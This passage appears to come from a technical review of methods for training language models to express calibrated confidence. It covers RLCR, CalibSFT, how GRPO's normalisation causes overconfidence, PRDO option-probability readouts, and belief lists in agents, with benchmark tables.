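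CalibSFT raised RLCR's in-domain AUROC from 0.736 to 0.796 even when the model could only express its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". Three words leave little room for a wider range of confidence, which suggests that range does not fully explain the improvement.

On the in-domain benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers, from 0.719 to 0.824. The claim that RLCR fails to teach this separation is therefore also too strong. During training, however, AUROC fell from above 0.70 to below 0.69 with RLCR and two similar methods. The two measurements may differ because training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, which leaves out the easiest and hardest ones.

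This selection may have contributed to the overconfidence on hard questions. If all eight responses are wrong, RLCR still gives a higher reward to those with lower confidence, so the group contains useful information about calibration, but the procedure discarded these groups. The selection cannot explain all of CalibSFT's benefit, however, because one of the five methods trained on every question and also improved.

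CalibSFT also increases the compute needed for training. Generating 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for a 200-step RLCR run, and the fine-tuning took another 9. A developer can reuse the responses for other training methods on the same model.

### The warm-up in RLCR's mathematics experiment

Damani and colleagues used a supervised warm-up before RLCR to make the model's written analyses more specific. They had the untrained model solve 500 problems and asked DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, to check each solution step by step. They then trained the model on its own solutions followed by DeepSeek-R1's analyses. The examples contained no confidence numbers.

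| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The warm-up greatly improved AUROC in-domain, with almost no loss of accuracy. Out of domain, it improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, leaving it below the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages abilities the model already had. The lower ECE may not be worth this loss to a user who needs correct answers.

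CalibSFT caused no such loss, although it used far more examples. One possible reason is that the model wrote these examples itself, apart from the changed confidence number, whereas the warm-up taught the model to imitate another model's analyses. Damani and colleagues also started from a base model, which may lose abilities more easily in a short supervised stage than CalibSFT's starting model, Qwen3-8B, which was already fine-tuned.

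The warm-up taught the model to check solutions step by step, without involving confidence numbers, and this was enough to improve the confidence estimates that the model later learned to state.

### How GRPO's normalisation can cause overconfidence

The training algorithm can also prevent a model from reaching the best policy, even when the model samples suitable confidences. Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models severely overconfident when they predict uncertain events.

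Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. In a group of eight predictions of this event, four are 0.7 and four are 0.9. The reward for each prediction is minus its squared error, and all eight are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
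| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the prediction of 0.9 has a negative average advantage, so training correctly makes it less likely. The standard deviation is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal in size, although the loss was four times as large before. The prediction of 0.9 then has a positive average advantage because it is closer to the outcome 70% of the time. The same calculation favours 0.99 over 0.9, so the model's predictions continue towards certainty. For an event with a chance below 50%, they move towards zero.

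Bereket and Leskovec first tested this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own true probability, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO pushed predictions to 0.99 for every kind of event with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every kind below it. ECE was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 when they removed the division.

Qwen3-4B was then trained on data from gene experiments to predict the chance that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes.

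| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO compares it with an estimate from a separately trained model. Neither divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

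They did not train a model with the squared error, but their analysis of its advantages showed the same bias.

### When the bias applies to question answering

In question answering, some responses to the same question may be right and others wrong. The calculation above applies directly when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, because RLCR's correctness reward is then the same for every response and cancels out, leaving only the squared error. If a model answers each question of some kind the same way every time, and is right on 70% of those questions, standard GRPO would push its confidence towards 1.

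In a group with both right and wrong responses, the division uses the same standard deviation for both, so it doesn't shrink the penalties for wrong answers more than the rewards for right ones. The bias should therefore be weaker in these groups. Wang, Luo and colleagues give a training objective that includes the division, but for most of their methods they discarded the groups whose responses were all right or all wrong, where the division should do the most harm.

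*EmoCaliber* (2025) describes a failure that fits this explanation. It trained a model to recognise emotions in images, using the RLCR reward and standard GRPO, and most of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. Removing the division and switching to a logarithmic reward largely fixed the problem, but the paper made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

When a group contains only two different rewards, the division also makes the advantages depend on how many responses received each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* identifies this as a reason models ignore a confidence threshold given in the prompt. Changing the threshold changes the penalty for a wrong answer, but the division removes most of that difference before it affects training.

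The division may be worth keeping in other settings. Ma and colleagues note that it makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward and gives a less noisy signal. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), it sped up learning on a maze task in which the model had two attempts. The model didn't state its confidence in that task, so the result isn't evidence about calibration.

Wang and colleagues trained the three formats without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, citing Bereket and Leskovec as well as Damani and colleagues, who had removed it for RLCR. Puri and colleagues also removed it when they trained models on sets of answers. The bias from this division therefore cannot explain the differences between formats in these experiments. A developer who repeats them with standard GRPO could get worse calibration in every format.

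### Does the distribution format only provide a better start?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the distribution format keeps its advantage after training because it starts from a better position. The CalibSFT results make this plausible, since a different start can improve the final calibration even with the same format and reward. A model using the distribution format also begins with lower confidence in its top answer, so training can reinforce moderate confidences from the first step.

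If the starting score were the main cause, formats with better scores before training should also have better scores afterward. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's Brier scores before and after training on HotpotQA.

| Format | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Clinical cases before | Clinical cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number, short prompt | 0.632 | 0.156 | 0.585 | 0.421 |
| Single number, long prompt | 0.433 | 0.168 | 0.544 | 0.319 |
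| Ranked candidates | 0.550 | 0.160 | 0.527 | 0.265 |
| Distribution | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.330 | 0.230 |

The distribution did best before and after training on both tests, but the other formats' final results didn't closely follow their starting results. On HotpotQA, the single number did much better with the long prompt than with the short prompt before training, but slightly worse after it. On clinical cases, ranked candidates led the short-prompt single number by only 0.058 before training and by 0.156 after it, and the initial lead cannot by itself explain why the gap grew.

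The mathematics results are a clearer counterexample. On OlympiadBench, the distribution format had a worse Brier score than the single-number format before training but a better one after training.

The starting score may be the wrong measure, because a format with a poor average score could still produce the varied confidences that reinforcement learning needs. Wang and colleagues did not report how much the confidences varied in each format. A format can also cause the model to start with an unhelpful habit, such as making the confidences in a set sum to 1 when all the answers are probably wrong.

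The format may also keep helping after training, because the prompt still makes the model divide its confidence among several answers. This would improve calibration on unfamiliar questions even if all formats had started training from the same position.

A direct test would give the single-number format the same starting confidences as the distribution format. Before reinforcement learning, a developer could have Qwen3-4B answer the HotpotQA training questions with the distribution prompt, then fine-tune a copy to write the same top answers with the same confidences in the single-number format. Unlike CalibSFT, this fine-tuning would use no information about which answers are right. A second copy, fine-tuned on the original distribution responses, would control for the effects of supervised training. The developer would then train both copies on HotpotQA using reinforcement learning, with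 the same reward and without the division, in several repeated runs.

If the single number then did as well as the distribution on clinical cases, the distribution's advantage would be due to its better start. If a large gap remained on clinical cases even though the copies started with equally good confidences on HotpotQA, the format itself would be helping the model with unfamiliar questions.

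## Distributions read from the model's option probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, software can compute a full distribution over the options from the model's token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write one. When the response reaches the marker "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software takes the probabilities of the option letters and divides each by their total. If A has 0.54, B has 0.27, C has 0.09 and all other tokens share 0.10, the distribution is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Gao and colleagues call this a readout. They use the most probable option as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence.

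A readout requires no extra text, whereas in the distribution format the model has to reason about each probability and write a list. The readout also avoids the ties that come from writing round numbers, because it can distinguish 0.970 from 0.973. Lin and colleagues' objection that token probabilities depend on wording doesn't apply here, because each option has only one letter. The readout can still change if the model reasons through the question again.

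The main drawback of this method is that it needs a fixed list of options and access to the token probabilities. Some open questions can be converted to fit it. Gao and colleagues turn mathematics problems into yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer is right. *SanSi* uses the different answers sampled from another model as the options. The probabilities of these answers then sum to 1 even if they are all wrong, unless the list also includes "None of the above".

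### Training the readout

Gao and colleagues train the readout with Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO). The model writes four rationales (its written reasoning) for each question, and each resulting distribution receives the full Brier reward. Because the reward is a smooth function of the option probabilities, training can adjust them directly, without sampling answers and comparing their rewards as GRPO does. The rationales themselves are not rewarded, and a penalty keeps them close to what the model would have written before this training.

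PRDO scores each of the four distributions separately, not their average. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, and two rationales lead to opposite conclusions, each with full confidence. The average distribution, 0.5 and 0.5, matches the true probabilities and has an expected reward of 0.5. But a user who sees only one rationale gets a distribution with an expected reward of 0. In three of four comparisons, scoring the distributions separately gave a significantly better Brier score for a single response.

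On questions with one known answer, the correctness reward and the Brier reward are both highest when the model puts all the probability on that answer. They differ on questions that the model cannot yet tell apart, where the correctness reward still favours certainty, while the Brier reward favours probabilities that match how often each option is correct.

The experiments used four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The main task was MMLU-Pro, with 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. The two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, also learned to check proposed answers to GSM8K problems. Gao and colleagues used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to measure how well confidence ranks the answers. To calculate it, they sort the answers by confidence, find the error rate among the top 1, 2, 3 and so on, and average these rates. A lower AURC is better, and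 a random order gives a value close to the model's overall error rate.

### What temperature scaling leaves

Gao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every method, using 300 separate questions. A high temperature moves confidence towards 10% for a distribution over ten options, but it cannot lower a single confidence number below 50%. Temperature scaling can therefore correct more overconfidence in the distribution than in the single number.

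Scaling removed most of the difference in calibration error between PRDO and GRPO with a correctness reward, but not the difference in ranking. For Qwen3-0.6B on MMLU-Pro, scaling lowered ECE from 0.614 to 0.044 for GRPO and from 0.120 to 0.030 for PRDO. After scaling, AURC was still higher for GRPO (0.605) than for PRDO (0.444). Before scaling, the GRPO models gave at least 99% confidence to more than 60% of their wrong answers on this benchmark, and scaling could do little to separate these from the right answers.

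On all four models, PRDO's multi-class Brier score on MMLU-Pro was 0.068 to 0.080 better than GRPO's, and its accuracy was 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher. Gao and colleagues also used separate questions to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate below 20% with a statistical guarantee. With PRDO's better ranking, Phi-4-mini, the largest model, could then answer 34% to 38% of the test questions. None of the 12 GRPO runs on MMLU-Pro had a threshold that met the guarantee.

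### The comparison with RLCR

The next table compares PRDO with RLCR after temperature scaling. The Brier scores are multi-class scores.

| Model and task | Accuracy, PRDO minus RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, PRDO | AURC, RLCR | AURC, PRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | +5.6 points | 0.848 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | +2.6 points | 0.767 | 0.670 | 0.478 | 0.317 |
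| Qwen3-0.6B, checking answers | −2.8 points | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, checking answers | −0.7 points | 0.121 | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.062 |

PRDO keeps its advantage on MMLU-Pro after recalibration. On the checking task, PRDO ranked answers better only for the smaller model, where it was also less accurate.

Gao and colleagues had to adapt RLCR to produce a distribution. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer and one confidence number, but not the analysis of uncertainty that Damani and colleagues included. At test time, Gao and colleagues took the most probable option in the readout as the answer, assigned it the written confidence, and split the remaining probability equally among the other options.

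The equal split puts RLCR at a disadvantage on the multi-class Brier score, because the score also covers options whose probabilities RLCR never trained. The ordinary Brier score for the top answer is fairer. For Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, this score was 0.229 for RLCR and 0.181 for PRDO, so about half of the gap in the multi-class score came from the top answer. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored about 0.24 for RLCR and 0.25 for PRDO. PRDO's confidences therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than RLCR's, which did so only slightly. During training, RLCR's stated confidence settled near the model's average accuracy.

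RLCR might do better in its original form. Damani and colleagues used a larger model and eight times as many responses per question. The version compared here also omits the analysis, which matters because removing it from a trained RLCR model made the Brier score hardly better than that of giving the same confidence every time. Gao and colleagues decided to make this comparison only after seeing the test results in the RLCR logs, although they report the results regardless of the outcome.

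Much of PRDO's advantage over RLCR on MMLU-Pro doesn't depend on training after the model has reasoned. A baseline trained to answer immediately, using the logarithmic score on the correct options, had an AURC of 0.473 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.383 for Qwen3-1.7B, which closed 85% and 59% of the gap between RLCR and PRDO. On the checking task's validation questions, this baseline was much less accurate than PRDO, at 67.6% against 78.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 70.4% against 92.1% for Qwen3-1.7B.

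Another control kept PRDO's direct training but replaced the Brier reward with the expected correctness reward. Its AURC was worse in three of four comparisons, so the scoring rule contributes to PRDO's better ranking.

These results show that training a full distribution can improve ranking in a way that temperature scaling cannot reproduce. No model in the experiment wrote a distribution, so the results can't establish whether the written distribution format would keep its advantage over a single number after recalibration. The experiment also didn't test RLCR on new kinds of question, where the written formats differed most.

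PRDO's lower accuracy on the checking task may come from leaving the reasoning unrewarded. When Gao and colleagues continued training Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO after PRDO, accuracy rose to 83.0%, compared with 78.7% after the same amount of further PRDO training. But before scaling, the model gave at least 99% confidence to 71.0% of its wrong answers after GRPO and 6.0% after PRDO.

### Learning from one sampled option

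PRDO uses the right answer to score every option at once. When the only feedback is whether the sampled option was right, training can instead use the reward described earlier, correctness minus the probability the model gave that option. The average update follows half the gradient of the multi-class Brier score, so training still favours honest probabilities.

*SanSi* compared this reward with supervised training. Its model passes its internal state through the same 24 layers eight times instead of writing reasoning before the readout, and training applies to the option probabilities after each pass. Both versions of the model started with the same 200 steps of supervised training. For the remaining 800 steps, one continued with supervised training, and the other sampled 32 options after each pass and learned from their rewards.

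| Measure | Supervised | Sampled-option reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC for detecting missing evidence | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Confident answers when key evidence was missing | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The test covered about 10,000 questions from 59 sources, with three training runs per version. Accuracy was nearly the same across versions. The sampled-option reward gave a lower ECE in all three runs, but the model trained with it was slightly worse at detecting when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it.

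The lower ECE may come from the scoring rule rather than from reinforcement learning. The supervised version used the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores, whereas the sampled-option reward follows the Brier score alone. Supervised training with only the logarithmic score gave an ECE of 0.104, so ECE fell as training relied more on the Brier score. Supervised training with the Brier score alone would be the right comparison.

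The supervised start also has a practical benefit. If the model gives the correct option of two a probability of only 0.02, it rarely samples that option, so the average push towards it is about 25 times weaker under the sampled-option reward than under the logarithmic score.

### Belief statements in agents

An agent that gathers evidence over several steps needs to judge its uncertainty before it answers so that it can decide when to stop. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to list, before each action, the answers they still considered possible. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the agent should write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and lift another cup. The list contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that one cup is more likely than another.

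The simulator contains the rules of each task, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given the evidence so far. A planning program uses these probabilities to work out how good each action is. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the program would choose the same action. In the cup example, lifting cup 2 or 4 gives a reward of about 0, while guessing that the object is under cup 4 gives −7.42, even if the guess is correct.

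The main version of the method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), does not reward the written list, but a variant adds a reward for it. In the cup example, this reward is −0.07 for the accurate list, −2.64 for a list of all four cups, and −9.92 for a list with only cup 4.

Sin and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HiddenGames, a set of games, and tested them on new versions of those games and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small moving window. In RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens. RLVB raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while GRPO with a reward for the final answer lowered it by 1.0 point.

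The next table shows the results of changing the reward for Qwen3-VL-4B. All the trained versions used the same smaller training set, and all four wrote a list before each action.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and list | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| List only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

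Rewarding the list made it more accurate but did not lead to better decisions. On HiddenGames, the list matched the evidence exactly on 57% of turns when the reward covered both the list and the action, and on 39% when it covered only the action. But the agent also became too ready to act when the list named only one answer. If the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% under the action-only reward. The list-only run also dropped a rule that blocks training on actions the planning program rejects, so its poor results may not be entirely due to the reward.

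RLVB made the agents' actions more consistent with their lists of possible answers, even though it didn't reward the lists themselves. Before training, when the list named several answers and the evidence was insufficient, the agents still gave a single answer on 3% to 68% of turns across the three models and three benchmarks. After training, they did this on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

The trained agents were more accurate because they gathered more evidence before answering, not because they interpreted it better. On HiddenGames, Sin and colleagues attribute a gain of 26.7 percentage points to the additional evidence and a loss of 8.5 points to less accurate answers at the same level of evidence. Even when the evidence was sufficient to identify the answer, the trained agents answered correctly only 65.7% of the time on these games.
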